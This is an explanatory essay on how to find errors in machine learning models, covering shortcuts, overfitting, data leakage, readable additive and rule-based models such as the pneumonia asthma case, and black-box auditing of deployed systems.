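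A knee doesn't reveal what someone drinks, but an X-ray contains other information. In a separate paper on the same X-rays, *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) predicted with over 95 percent accuracy which clinical centre had taken an image, and found that patients differed considerably between centres. If people in one city drink more beer than people in another, a model that can recognise the centre can predict beer drinking better than chance. ZME Science reports that models could also predict the patient's sex with 98.7 percent accuracy and race with 92.1 percent.

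The researchers tried to remove these clues, but their own institution, Dartmouth Health, reported only marginal success in *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*. Hill explained there that when they prevented the model from learning one element, it would "instead learn another it previously ignored". Similarly, if the first hospital in the tag example covered the tags and retrained the model, the new model might use the scanner's typical brightness instead.

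NHPR's *Dartmouth study shows AI could be 'double-edged sword' in medical research* reports that the models used race, gender, city and scanner to identify the beer drinkers. But the researchers, quoted in Health Imaging, cautioned that a model's ability to learn these variables doesn't prove that it uses them for another task. The study therefore gives strong evidence that the predictions did not come from knee anatomy, but weaker evidence about their actual source.

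Readers could reject the beer model without knowing its rule because the task was absurd. If the same network had predicted future knee pain with an AUC of 0.73, the result could have passed for a medical discovery. Schilling told NHPR that the reason for a prediction matters less in other settings, such as blocking a suspicious credit card payment. That seems reasonable where mistakes do little harm and are noticed quickly, since a customer whose card stops working will usually call the bank.

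### What a clean test does catch

Strict overfitting is different, because a held-out test can detect it without anyone knowing the rule. Suppose the developer fixes the rule before the test and the n test cases are independent draws from the same source. A standard result in statistics, Hoeffding's inequality, then limits the chance that the measured accuracy is more than ε away from the true accuracy on that source:

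chance of a larger error ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

For the 2,000 held-out loans in the earlier example, the chance that the measured accuracy is off by more than 5 points is at most 2e^(−10), or less than one in 10,000. This bound doesn't depend on what the rule is or how complicated it is. The 21-point gap between training and held-out accuracy in that example is far too large to be luck, and the lender can see it without reading the model's parameters. As long as the test is clean, opacity doesn't make this kind of error harder to detect.

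Developers can spoil a test by using it repeatedly. If 1,000 models guess at random on 100 yes-or-no cases, each has a true accuracy of 50 percent, but the best of them will typically score about 66 percent by luck. A developer who reports only that score will appear to have found a model that works, but it will probably score around 50 percent on 100 new cases. When a developer picks from k models on the same test, the limit above becomes k times larger. For 1,000 models and 2,000 loans, the chance that any score is off by more than 5 points is still at most about 9 percent, so a large test can be reused many times. This calculation assumes that the developer had all the models ready before testing. If each score influences the design of the next model, multiplying by k no longer gives a valid limit.

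How much worse a model chosen for its high score does on new data seems to vary. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) compares models trained with different random seeds on two test sets. It measures certified robustness, the share of inputs for which a proof guarantees that small changes won't alter the output, rather than accuracy. For handwritten digits, results on the two sets had a correlation of at least 96.6 percent, so seeds that did well on one set also tended to do well on the other. For images of frost on Mars, the correlation was weak, so choosing the best seed on one set gave little assurance of a good result on the other.

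### Leakage

A test is also misleading when information from the test cases, or about their answers, gets into the model in a way that wouldn't happen in real use. This is called data leakage. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) examines a widely used collection of 21,417 real and 23,481 fake news articles, on which researchers often report accuracy above 99 percent.

Verma found three leaks. The real and fake articles had no subject labels in common, so a model that saw only the subject label got a perfect score. The name of the news agency Reuters appeared in 99.2 percent of the real articles and 0.04 percent of the fake ones. With an ordinary random split, 1,739 of the 8,978 test articles also appeared word for word in the training data. Such duplicates can hide overfitting, because a model gets credit in the test for articles it has merely memorised.

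Fixing the leaks changed the score little. Verma measured performance with F1, which combines false alarms and missed cases into one number with a maximum of 1. Without the subject labels, a simple word-counting model scored 0.9935, and also removing the duplicates and the agency's name lowered this to 0.9814. Removing the duplicates alone lowered the score by about 0.007, which suggests that the model could have classified most of those articles correctly without memorising them. Verma's claim that roughly a fifth of the original test score came from memorised text therefore looks too strong.

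The remaining difference was mostly in house style. Words such as "said" and the names of weekdays indicated Reuters copy, while "video" and "featured image" indicated web publishers. Even after Verma deleted the 1,000 most heavily weighted words, the model scored 0.926. Performance barely fell on articles published later than the training data, because the publishers' styles had not changed. It fell more on different topics, and it fell further for DistilBERT, a neural network that had done better than the word-counting model on the ordinary test.

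Finally, Verma tested the models on LIAR, a separate collection of short political statements checked by journalists. Their AUC was between 0.54 and 0.57, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. LIAR's statements average about 18 words, compared with 415 for the news articles, so the change in format may explain some of the drop. Still, the ordinary test score had given no sign that the models would do little better than guessing on other political claims.

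Leakage and shortcuts also affect tests of newer systems. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) cites earlier research in which language models scored higher on public mathematics tests than on equivalent unpublished ones, probably because some of the public questions were in their training data. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) reports that the answer to more than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench, a test of visual and spatial understanding, is "2", so a model can get those questions right without using any visual information.

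### What the decision-maker sees

A developer who suspects any of these problems can split the data, remove duplicates or collect a new test set. A hospital manager who reads "95 percent accurate" in a brochure can't do this without the test images. The manager also can't tell how many times the developer used the test or how many hospitals the images came from. Published research often gives little more detail. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* cites a review of 41 randomised trials of machine learning, of which only 7 percent reported details of the system's errors.

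Decision-makers can ask for more than one test result. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026), a study of fake news and sarcasm detection, found that models were relying on the length of the text, which an ordinary held-out test could not reveal. The paper recommends reporting accuracy on held-out data, accuracy on at least one other dataset without retraining, and a check that controls for length. For the chest X-ray model, the other dataset would come from a second hospital. Testing on it would expose rule B if that hospital used its tags differently, but not if both hospitals tagged the same kind of patient.

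## What can a reader catch when the rule is readable?

Rule B in the chest X-ray example answers "disease" whenever a text tag is present. A radiologist who could read that rule would reject it without a second hospital's data, or even a test image. The argument for rule transparency generalises from cases like this one, and it has three premises:

1. A person who reads the whole rule sees every feature it uses, including features that nobody thought to test.
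2. Some bad features conflict with what the reader, or an expert whom the reader can ask, already knows about the subject.
3. People notice these conflicts and investigate them before the model causes harm.

If all three are true, people can find rule-level errors in a readable model that an ordinary held-out test would miss.

Whether a reader catches an error in a readable rule depends mostly on background knowledge. The rule lists features and their effects, but nothing in the list marks an item as wrong. The radiologist objects to the tag because they know a ward prints it and it isn't a sign of the disease, a fact the data don't contain. A loan officer has no comparable knowledge about the browser condition, so reading it helps much less.

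A reader can see every feature in a short rule, almost by definition. This doesn't hold for a rule with thousands of terms, or one whose inputs mean nothing individually, such as single pixels. Experiments are needed to test whether people notice and investigate what they could see.

### Reading one curve at a time

A rule with three conditions is easy to read but too crude for many problems. Additive models can be far more detailed and still let a person examine one feature at a time. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, use this form:

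g(E[y]) = b₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Suppose y is 1 if a patient dies and 0 if the patient survives, so that E[y] is the estimated probability of death, p. The function g converts p to log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), so that the model can add up contributions without producing a probability below 0 or above 1. The number b₀ is a starting score that is the same for every patient. Each fⱼ is a curve that gives the points to add for each value of one feature, such as age. Each fᵢⱼ gives the points to add for a pair of features that matter in combination, and a reader can view it as a coloured map.

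In Caruana and colleagues' model of deaths from pneumonia, the average risk of about 10 percent corresponds to a score of −2.2. Being 86 years old adds about 0.35 to the score, which raises the risk to 14 percent for a patient who is otherwise average. If that patient also has a temperature above 41.5°C, the score rises by at least one more point, for a risk of 30 percent or more.

A doctor inspects the model by checking whether each graph rises and falls where medical knowledge suggests it should. Jumps, dips and stretches based on few patients need an explanation. A given temperature adds the same number of points for every patient, apart from any paired terms that include temperature, so one graph shows almost all of temperature's effect.

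A person can read all 56 graphs in the pneumonia model, 46 for single features and 10 for pairs that the training procedure picked from 1,035 candidates. But when the researchers used the same method to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, the model had more than 4,000 terms. Instead of examining them all, they showed the six terms that added most to the risk of each of three patients. Someone could check a single prediction this way, but might never look at a term that harms a different kind of patient.

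### The asthma rule

The best-known example of a reader catching a bad rule comes from a 1990s project that tried to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) compared eight models that estimated a patient's risk of dying. Using records from 78 US hospitals, they trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on another 4,352.

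*The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes one model made of if-then rules. A typical rule predicted high risk if systolic blood pressure was below 60. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) recalls that the program learned that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia.

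Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor, so the team asked them about the rule. The doctors thought the pattern was probably real. People with asthma pay attention to their breathing and seek help early, and hospitals usually admitted those with pneumonia straight away, often to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

The rule was therefore correct about past patients but dangerous for deciding whom to admit. A hospital that used it to send asthma patients home would have withdrawn the care that made the rule true. The held-out test could not reveal this danger, because its patients had received the same kind of care.

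Cooper and colleagues had stated the project's underlying assumption that patients with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. The asthma rule identified a group of patients for whom this was false, although it sounds reasonable in general.

The team also trained a neural network, which Caruana and colleagues describe as the most accurate model. The team assumed it had learned the asthma pattern too, since it had trained on the same data. That problem alone would not have ruled the network out, because they could have fixed it, for example by retraining the network without the asthma patients. They worried more about similar patterns they did not know about. Pregnant women might also have received unusually intensive care, and nobody could check for this by looking through the network's 600 or so weights.

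The researchers used logistic regression instead, an additive model in which each input's effect is a straight line. It had also learned to associate asthma with lower risk, but they could correct this by changing one weight.

Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues trained their additive model on the same patients, and it learned the asthma pattern again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the estimated risk, probably for similar reasons. The original team had not noticed either pattern. Caruana says the rule-based system had not learned rules about chest pain, so its readers could not have found that pattern there. The missed patterns support the decision not to use the network. They also mean that reading one model is an unreliable way to find out what another has learned.

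Some of the evidence for this story is indirect. Cooper and colleagues list asthma among their variables but do not report the rule, so the account of its discovery comes from project members writing about two decades later. Nobody confirmed that the network had learned the pattern, but the pattern is well supported because a different kind of model found it in the same records.

### Faults in the records

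A reader can also find mistakes in the data. Chen, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data*, found a strange heart rate curve in the pneumonia model. The model added 0.22 points for heart rates between 38 and 125, which includes normal rates, and assigned the lowest risk, −0.04, to a heart rate of zero.

The model predicted the same raised risk for all heart rates between very low and very high because no patient in the data had a recorded rate in that range. It had filled the gap using the rates on either side, which are both dangerous. For 91 percent of patients, staff had entered a zero because the rate was normal or not mentioned.

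A held-out test would not reveal this error either, because the test records use zeros in the same way. The error would appear only when a hospital entered actual heart rates. A patient with a rate of 80 would get a score 0.26 points too high, raising the estimated odds of death by about 30 percent. Chen and colleagues expect most other models trained on these data, including neural networks, to have a similar error. They corrected their own model by resetting that part of the curve to about the level learned for zero.

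Chen and colleagues add that previous users of the data had not noticed the problem, although Cooper and colleagues had already explained in a note to a table that the database records both normal and missing values as zero. The curve showed how this coding would affect a patient with a normal heart rate.

Researchers usually fill in missing values with estimates, which can introduce new errors. In models of deaths in intensive care, Chen and colleagues found that filling gaps with another model's predictions could leave spikes in the curves. The filled-in values did not have the same relationship to risk as the measured ones.

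Doctors' habits can also show up in a curve. HealthManagement's *Hidden risk from round numbers in clinical decisions* describes a 2025 paper in which Lengerich, Caruana, Nunnally and colleagues used additive models to look for sudden changes in risk at round numbers. If doctors start a treatment only when a blood test passes a round threshold, patients just short of it may be almost as ill but go untreated. There is no biological reason for risk to jump at a round number, so a reader who sees such a jump can suspect that it comes from medical practice.

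### Conditions that rest on a few patients

A reader can also find hints of strict overfitting in a readable rule. The rule learner in the pneumonia project could accept a strong enough rule even if it covered only one patient that the other rules didn't, and its final models had between 90 and 427 rules. A hypothetical example is a rule that predicts survival for patients aged 71 or 72 with a heart murmur and a sodium level of 133, where four training patients met these conditions and all survived.

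A doctor would already find the narrow ranges odd, and the count of only four patients makes the rule harder to believe. About 11 percent of the training patients died, so four patients chosen at random would all survive about 63 percent of the time (0.89⁴). The evidence is even weaker if the program searched thousands of possible rules before finding this one. If 100 patients had met the conditions and all survived, luck would be a much poorer explanation, because the chance of that is less than one in 100,000 (0.89¹⁰⁰).

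A held-out test could easily miss overfitting on this scale. The 4,352 test patients would probably include only about two who met these conditions, so a mistake about them would hardly affect the overall score. But a reader can find the conditions in the rule and ask how many patients they are based on.

Additive models can use error bars to show how uncertain each curve is. Caruana and colleagues refitted their model on 100 random resamples of the data and plotted how much each curve varied. The age curve drops after 100, as if the very oldest patients were safer. There were few patients over 95 and the error bars there are wide, so the researchers suspected mild overfitting. They also thought the drop might be real, since people who live past 100 may have unusual traits that help them survive. The graph alone can't settle the question, but another sample of patients could help.

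There is also a mathematical link between simplicity and overfitting. Rudin and Carlson (2019), in *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, present a result called the Occam's razor bound. If the training procedure chooses from M models that the developer listed before seeing the data, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ training error + √((ln M + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

where n is the number of training examples. With 9,847 patients, a list of one million possible models and δ = 0.05, the last term is 0.029. The error on new patients from the same source would therefore be at most 2.9 percentage points above the training error, even without a held-out test.

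For a network with 600 weights, each stored as a 32-bit number, the number of possible models, M, is 2¹⁹²⁰⁰ and the last term of the bound is 0.82, which guarantees almost nothing. The network did well on the test patients, but the developer needed that test to find out whether it had overfitted. A useful guarantee comes from a short list of models rather than from readability, so a million incomprehensible formulas would give the same bound as a million readable ones.

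### Does a readable model cost accuracy?

The main objection to readable rules is that they may be less accurate. In *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005) argue for seeking the highest possible predictive performance. If using a less accurate model means that more patients are sent home and die, people reading its rule would have to catch enough errors to offset those deaths.

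Caruana and colleagues report that on one pneumonia dataset the 1990s neural network had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, which is a substantial loss. On the dataset from the asthma story, the difference was only about 0.02. The newer additive models closed most or all of such gaps on the two tasks in the 2015 paper, as their AUCs show:

| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Return to hospital within 30 days |
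|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model, single features | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest (an average of many trees) | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees (a sum of many small trees) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. The claim is strongest for structured data, meaning tables of individually meaningful features like age and blood pressure. Rudin explains that such data often allow many different models with nearly the same accuracy, and that a larger set of these models is more likely to include one that people can read.

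The pneumonia project fits this explanation quite well. Over the range that Cooper and colleagues examined, the error rates of all eight models were within one percentage point of each other. One model used nine variables and ten parameters, while the network used 46 variables and about 600 weights. However, the test could not detect small differences. Cooper and colleagues calculated that reliably distinguishing logistic regression from one of the other models would take about 450,000 patients on average. Even a difference of half a percentage point could matter in a disease that kills one patient in nine.

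A large set of good models may not include a readable one, and if it does, developers still have to find it. Having many near-equal models also causes underspecification. Rudin in effect proposes choosing among those models by readability instead of leaving the choice to a random seed.

A readable model can also make it easier to improve accuracy. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records dating back to the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed by at most 1 percent. Interpreting the results, correcting the data and retraining produced larger gains, and the most accurate final models were sparse and had meaningful features.

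Rudin's other main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. A three-rule model based on age and past crimes predicted this equally well. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs. If staff mistype 1 percent of them, about 73 percent of forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), so a shorter rule also gives staff fewer chances to make errors in individual cases.

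These comparisons date from 2019 or earlier and do not cover the neural networks since designed for tabular data. A hospital or court choosing a model in 2026 would need a new comparison on its own data, and it should check more than the average score. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, found that additive models with only a few variables can miss patterns and treat rare groups unfairly. A lender that shortened its model to make it readable could drop the one feature that mattered for a small group of borrowers.

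Rudin's reply is much weaker for images and language. Rudin acknowledges that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, but argues that developers can build some kinds of interpretability into vision models without losing accuracy. Rudin and Carlson show a simple model that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones with a single weight per pixel. A picture of the weights is easy to understand because ink at the left and right sides counts towards a zero. This works because every digit is in the middle of the image. A cow can be anywhere in a photograph, so no single pixel has a stable meaning and a reader would learn nothing from a curve for its brightness.

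Text has a similar problem. A model that adds up a score for each word is readable, which is why people could see that the word-counting model of fake news relied on Reuters house style. But such a model ignores word order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" get the same score. Large language models handle such differences far better, and nobody has a readable model that matches them across their range of tasks.

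### What a careful reader can still get wrong

Background knowledge can lead readers to reject a true pattern because it looks surprising. Caruana points out that an insurer estimating future costs would want to keep the asthma pattern, since patients with asthma do survive more often under current care. The same curve would be wrong for deciding whom to admit, so a reader has to know what the model is for.

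Doctors' judgement also reduced accuracy slightly in the pneumonia data. They had divided age into ten ranges and grouped the other measurements similarly. When Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on these ranges instead of letting it learn detailed curves, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

Even a reader who correctly identifies a bad pattern may not know what to replace it with. Caruana and colleagues suggest setting the asthma term to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. The size of that increase has to come from other studies or from doctors' estimates, because the records cover only patients in hospital and don't show how often patients with asthma die at home.

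Proxies are harder to spot because they look harmless. Rudin notes that age and criminal history correlate with race in all the criminal justice datasets her group has used. A rule based on age and past offences does not include race, and both features seem relevant, so a judge could approve it without learning how it affects different groups. To find that out, the judge would need to see the rule's results for each group.

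Removing a suspect feature can make an error harder to find. If developers delete asthma from the pneumonia data before training, the model might learn part of the pattern from wheezing, which looks like an ordinary medical sign. Caruana recommends keeping such features in the data and editing their effects after training.

Some models that people call readable are harder to read than they appear. The pneumonia project had one rule that predicted low risk for patients under 23 whose blood oxygen measurement was above 47.5, and another that predicted high risk for patients with systolic blood pressure below 60. A 20-year-old with an oxygen measurement of 80 and a systolic pressure of 55 matches both rules. The program settled such conflicts by adding up the strengths of all the rules on each side, so a doctor who had read only one of these rules could easily predict the wrong output.

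Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, measured how common these conflicts are in rule sets from two current tools. Among pairs of rules with different predictions, about 50 percent could apply to the same case in models from Orange, and 99 percent in models from Boomer. Boomer deliberately combines overlapping rules to improve accuracy, but as a result hardly any of its rules can be understood alone. The researchers counted conflicts in any logically possible case, and some of those cases may never occur in practice.

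Decision trees avoid such conflicts because each case follows only one path, but they often contain unnecessary conditions. Siala and colleagues examined 196 classification trees built with the popular software library scikit-learn and found that 175 had conditions that could be dropped without changing any prediction. On average, 33 percent of the conditions in those trees were unnecessary because other paths already gave the same answer. The questions about car ownership in the earlier loan tree are an example. Developers can use software to find and remove such conditions before anyone reads the tree.

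## How much can an auditor learn by querying a system whose rule is unknown?

Suppose the lender with the browser condition keeps its model secret but lets an auditor submit invented applications and read the decisions. The auditor has black-box access, which means they can only submit inputs and see outputs. They can still learn a lot about the rule if they know what to look for.

### Testing a suspicion

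The auditor first states the suspected fault, in this case that an applicant's browser changes the decision. They then write 30 applications, submit each one twice with only the browser changed, and compare the two decisions in each pair.

If the model always gives the same answer to the same application, a single decision that changes with the browser proves that the browser matters. But the browser only affects applicants who pass the conditions on debts and missed payments, so the choice of applications is important. If each application has a one in four chance of passing both, the chance that none of the 30 pairs reveals the browser's effect is 0.75³⁰, or less than 1 in 5,000. Even 11 pairs would give a 95 percent chance of finding it. If all 30 applications were for people deep in debt, however, the model would refuse them all and the auditor would not detect the effect.

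Some systems give slightly different outputs each time, so the auditor also needs a statistical test. Suppose the outcome differs in 12 of the 30 pairs, and the applicant who installed a browser does better in all 12. If the differences were random, a result this one-sided would occur about once in 2,000 audits (2 × 0.5¹²). If the outcome differs in none of the 30 pairs, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that the browser affects fewer than 10 percent of decisions on applications like these, but can't conclude that it has no effect.

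Social scientists tested people with paired inputs before anyone tested models that way. Cen and Alur's *AI Auditing and the Access Question* describes a 2004 study in which Bertrand and Mullainathan answered real job advertisements with fictitious résumés. Identical résumés got 50 percent more callbacks with White-sounding names than with African-American-sounding ones. SmarterArticles' *Medical AI Passed the Audit* (2026) describes a similar test of language-model teams. When the word "Black" was added to an emergency case, the teams rated it more urgent in 57 of 60 runs and less urgent in none.

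### Comparing groups, sites and machines

An auditor who compares paired inputs can miss a proxy. If a model uses postcodes that correlate with race, but not race itself, changing only the race on an application won't alter the decision. Comparing approval rates between racial groups can still reveal the proxy's effect.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treat this kind of audit as a hypothesis test. They write the requirement as a function g of the model f, so that the model complies if g(f) ≤ 0. If approval rates for two groups may differ by at most η, then

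g(f) = |rate₁ − rate₂| − η

The auditor can presume that the model complies and reject that presumption only if a compliant model would be very unlikely to produce the data. Failing to reject it doesn't prove compliance. Suppose η is zero and the lender approves 50 percent of one group and 45 percent of the other. A standard test would miss this gap about 70 percent of the time with 400 applicants from each group, and about 11 percent of the time with 2,000 from each. As Cen and Alur point out, a company has little reason to provide data under this presumption. If the auditor instead presumes a violation, the company has to provide enough evidence to rule it out.

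When the auditor already knows which gap to measure, extra queries seem to help more than access to the model's internals. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small networks to estimate the gap between two groups' average predictions in 1,650 simple classifiers. With a reasonably large auditing network, increasing the queries per estimate from 4 to 100 reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while adding access to internal activity reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. Choosing each batch of queries based on earlier answers can further reduce the number needed, as *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) found for two language-model systems.

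Comparing results across groups has exposed faults in deployed systems. In 2018, the Gender Shades study found that IBM's system misidentified the gender of dark-skinned women about 35 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent for light-skinned men (*Can AI be Auditable?*, 2025). A recent Stanford-led study of hiring assessments from the platform pymetrics found that roughly 29,000 more applications from Asian job seekers would have gone forward if, for each position, every racial group had advanced at the rate of the most-selected group (General, *AI hiring tool disproportionately screened out Asian applicants, study finds*, 2026).

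Earlier audits of the pymetrics assessments had found no significant racial disparities because they pooled results across jobs. In an invented example, a tool advances 40 of 100 Asian applicants and 60 of 100 others for one job, and 60 of 100 Asian applicants and 40 of 100 others for a second. Pooling the results hides both gaps because the tool advances half of each group overall. Even after splitting the results by job, an auditor would not know which features of the assessment caused the gaps.

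Outside auditors sometimes can't submit inputs to a system. An auditor can't, for example, send Uber thousands of invented driver profiles to see what it would pay them. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025) audited Uber's pay and pricing without the company's cooperation, relying on drivers' legal right to request their own data.

Testing at a new site or a later date needs a less specific suspicion, since the auditor only has to expect that something will differ. *Transfer learning for predicting acute myocardial infarction using electrocardiograms* (Nyström, Björkelund and colleagues, 2025) describes models that predict heart attacks within 30 days from the ECGs of patients with chest pain at eight Swedish hospitals. The models were tested on randomly chosen patients and separately on visits after 5 October 2018. AUCs were generally about one point lower on the later visits, so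 the models did not depend heavily on anything that changed between the two periods. However, both sets of patients came from the same hospitals, so the test would not have revealed a shortcut that stayed the same at those hospitals.

Nyström and colleagues also checked whether a model could use the ECG machine as a shortcut. They trained a separate model to predict heart attacks from equipment details, including brand, location, software version and cart number. Its AUC was 0.495, no better than guessing, so recognising the machine would have been of little use on its own, unlike recognising the clinical centre in the knee X-ray study.

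This check needs only the data, so a hospital can run it before anyone trains a model. It covers only recorded equipment details, and it could miss a detail that helps only in combination with the tracing. A positive result would not show whether the model used the shortcut. To find that out, the auditor would want tracings of the same heartbeat from two machines, which are much harder to obtain than two versions of a loan form.

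### A fault nobody suspects

Without a suspicion, the auditor can submit random inputs and hope to encounter the fault. If it affects a fraction e of inputs, the chance of missing it in n independent queries is (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − e) ≈ 3/e

| Share of inputs affected | Random queries for a 95 percent chance of meeting the fault |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
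| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

A computer can send 2,995 loan applications very quickly, so the number of queries is often a minor obstacle. But the auditor also has to recognise a wrong output. If they notice only one in ten, they need about ten times as many queries.

Even when an auditor recognises a mistake, it may look like an ordinary case-level error. If the model is also wrong on 5 percent of cases for unrelated reasons, 2,995 queries would turn up about 150 ordinary mistakes and three caused by the fault. To discover the fault, the auditor would have to work out that those three share a cause and what they have in common.

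The inputs also have to come from the population that the system will serve. An auditor who submits only photographs of cows in pastures won't learn whether the system recognizes a cow on a beach, even after a million queries.

In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) tested how much an auditor can find by querying a model when it knows the kind of fault but not where it is. They trained eight models on data from a large stroke trial to predict death or dependency, then made three flawed copies of each. One copy underestimated the risk for a subgroup, one reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and one had an implausible jump in risk at some value of age, blood pressure or time since the stroke. GPT-6 Astra, a language model, audited all 32 models three times each. It could run calculations and see predictions but didn't know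 which models had flaws.

The subgroup flaws affected between 6 and 13 percent of patients, so about 50 random queries would be enough to find an affected patient. Recognising the flaw was harder, because it would turn a 21.5 percent risk of death into a prediction of about 9 percent. That prediction is not obviously wrong for any one patient, so the auditor had to compare it with predictions for others.

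GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. All three failures were on the same model, which had the smallest of the reversed effects. Liu and Yang also wrote a script to look for these three kinds of flaw. Given a list of known risk factors, it found all 24 flaws.

GPT-6 Astra also reported many other problems, and 60 percent of the 1,089 reports that a program could check failed the check. Most of the failed reports described something that was in the model but too small to pass, such as a tiny step in a tree-based model's predictions. When a model had a flaw and the auditor found it, the auditor nearly always listed it first. But the auditor also listed problems in 21 of 24 runs on the unaltered models, so a hospital that received such a list would still have to check the first item.

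The prompt named the three kinds of problem to look for, so the experiment does not show what a language model would find without that help, as Liu and Yang acknowledge. A hospital worried about reversed risk factors could use this kind of audit today, but has much less evidence that querying would find a fault like the misread zeros in the pneumonia records.

Not knowing the rule therefore hinders an auditor most when nobody has a hypothesis. An auditor who suspects the browser matters can find the condition with a few dozen pairs of applications, so reading the rule would save perhaps an afternoon. Without that suspicion, the auditor could submit thousands of applications, see plausible approvals and refusals, and have no reason to compare them by browser. If the lender printed its three conditions, the same auditor would immediately see that one of them mentions the browser.

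### Deriving checks from data

Software can generate some of the hypotheses. In *Do Machine Learning Models Learn Statistical Rules Inferred from Data?*, Naik, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduce SQRL, a framework that derives plausibility checks from training data. They call the checks rules, but the checks describe what outputs normally look like, not how a model produces them.

The user gives SQRL a template, such as "if the object is a ___, its ___ lies between ___ and ___". SQRL fills in every combination of object and measurement, then sets the limits so that 98 percent of the training examples fall between them. One check for street scenes requires the box around a car to have an aspect ratio between 0.07 and 2.77. SQRL then counts how often a model's outputs break the checks, which it can do for street scenes without knowing the right answers. Naik and colleagues applied it to five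 tasks:

| Task | Checks generated | Checks used | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting heart disease from patient records | 292,129 | 400 | 26,083 |
| Classifying photographs | 73,032 | 340 | 7,716 |
| Finding objects in rainy street scenes | 252 | 252 | 8,108 |
| Filling in missing medical measurements | 35 | 35 | 157,772 |
| Judging the sentiment of financial news | 7,878 | 158 | 578 |

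A violation is not necessarily an error, since 2 percent of the training examples fall outside the limits by design. Naik and colleagues also adjusted the models to break fewer checks, and the results give some idea of how closely violations are related to errors. For the medical measurements, violations fell by about 69 percent and the average squared error by 32 percent. For the photographs, violations fell by 22 percent, but accuracy rose only from 80.47 to 80.51 percent. The models date from 2023 or earlier, so the counts are weak evidence about current systems.

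A more lasting weakness is that the method can miss faults that are present in the training data. SQRL could use the first hospital's X-rays to derive a check that tagged images usually show disease, and a model that relied on the tag would pass it. Checks based on outside knowledge avoid this problem, but someone has to think of them. Liu and Yang's script, for example, could detect a reversed risk factor because it had a list of factors that doctors already knew to raise or lower risk.

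### Is black-box access enough?

Cen and Alur argue that auditors should have at least black-box access. They compare four things a company could show an auditor: the training data, the training procedure, the model's structure without its parameters, and the trained model. Only the trained model fully determines how the system behaves, because the same data and procedure can produce models that behave differently, as with the image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds.

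An auditor can query a model without knowing how it works internally, so the same 30 pairs of loan applications can be used on a decision tree, a neural network or next year's replacement. The auditor can also test a model before deployment and on situations that haven't come up yet. Querying reveals less of a company's intellectual property than the other kinds of access, although someone could in theory reconstruct the whole model with enough queries.

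Cen and Alur add that people can misreport how they make hiring decisions, whereas the results of querying an AI system are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how it behaves in practice. That guarantee doesn't hold if the company controls the answers. Goyal and colleagues simulated a developer who sometimes returned the model's output for a different input. An auditing network that saw only the yes-or-no predictions did no better than chance at telling honest answers from manipulated ones (AUC about 0.50). On average, seeing the model's raw score raised the AUC by 0.08, and access to the model's internal layers raised it further.

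These were small classifiers with five inputs, and a determined developer might fake the internal activity too. Cen and Alur describe how auditors can also pose as ordinary users so that the company doesn't know which queries to manipulate.

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, accept that querying is useful but argue that it depends too much on which inputs the auditor chooses. Typical test sets can miss unusual failures, and a finite number of queries can't guarantee anything about a system without further assumptions. The 3/e calculation, for instance, assumes random inputs from the right population. Querying also gives little help with repairs, because it shows that a failure exists but not what caused it.

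The two positions are closer than the papers' titles suggest. Cen and Alur agree that black-box access is sometimes insufficient and that it can't reveal a developer's intentions. They put more weight on trade secrets and on audits that work across many systems, while Casper and colleagues put more weight on finding failures that nobody expected. Casper and colleagues have the better argument about finding such failures, though how much each additional kind of access helps depends on the fault.

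Auditors can search for errors faster if they have access to the model's weights. With queries alone, an auditor would need 50,177 queries to find out how each pixel of a 224 × 224 X-ray affects the output, one for the original image and one for each altered pixel. With the weights, a single backward calculation through the network estimates all 50,176 effects. The auditor can use these estimates to construct inputs that make the model fail.

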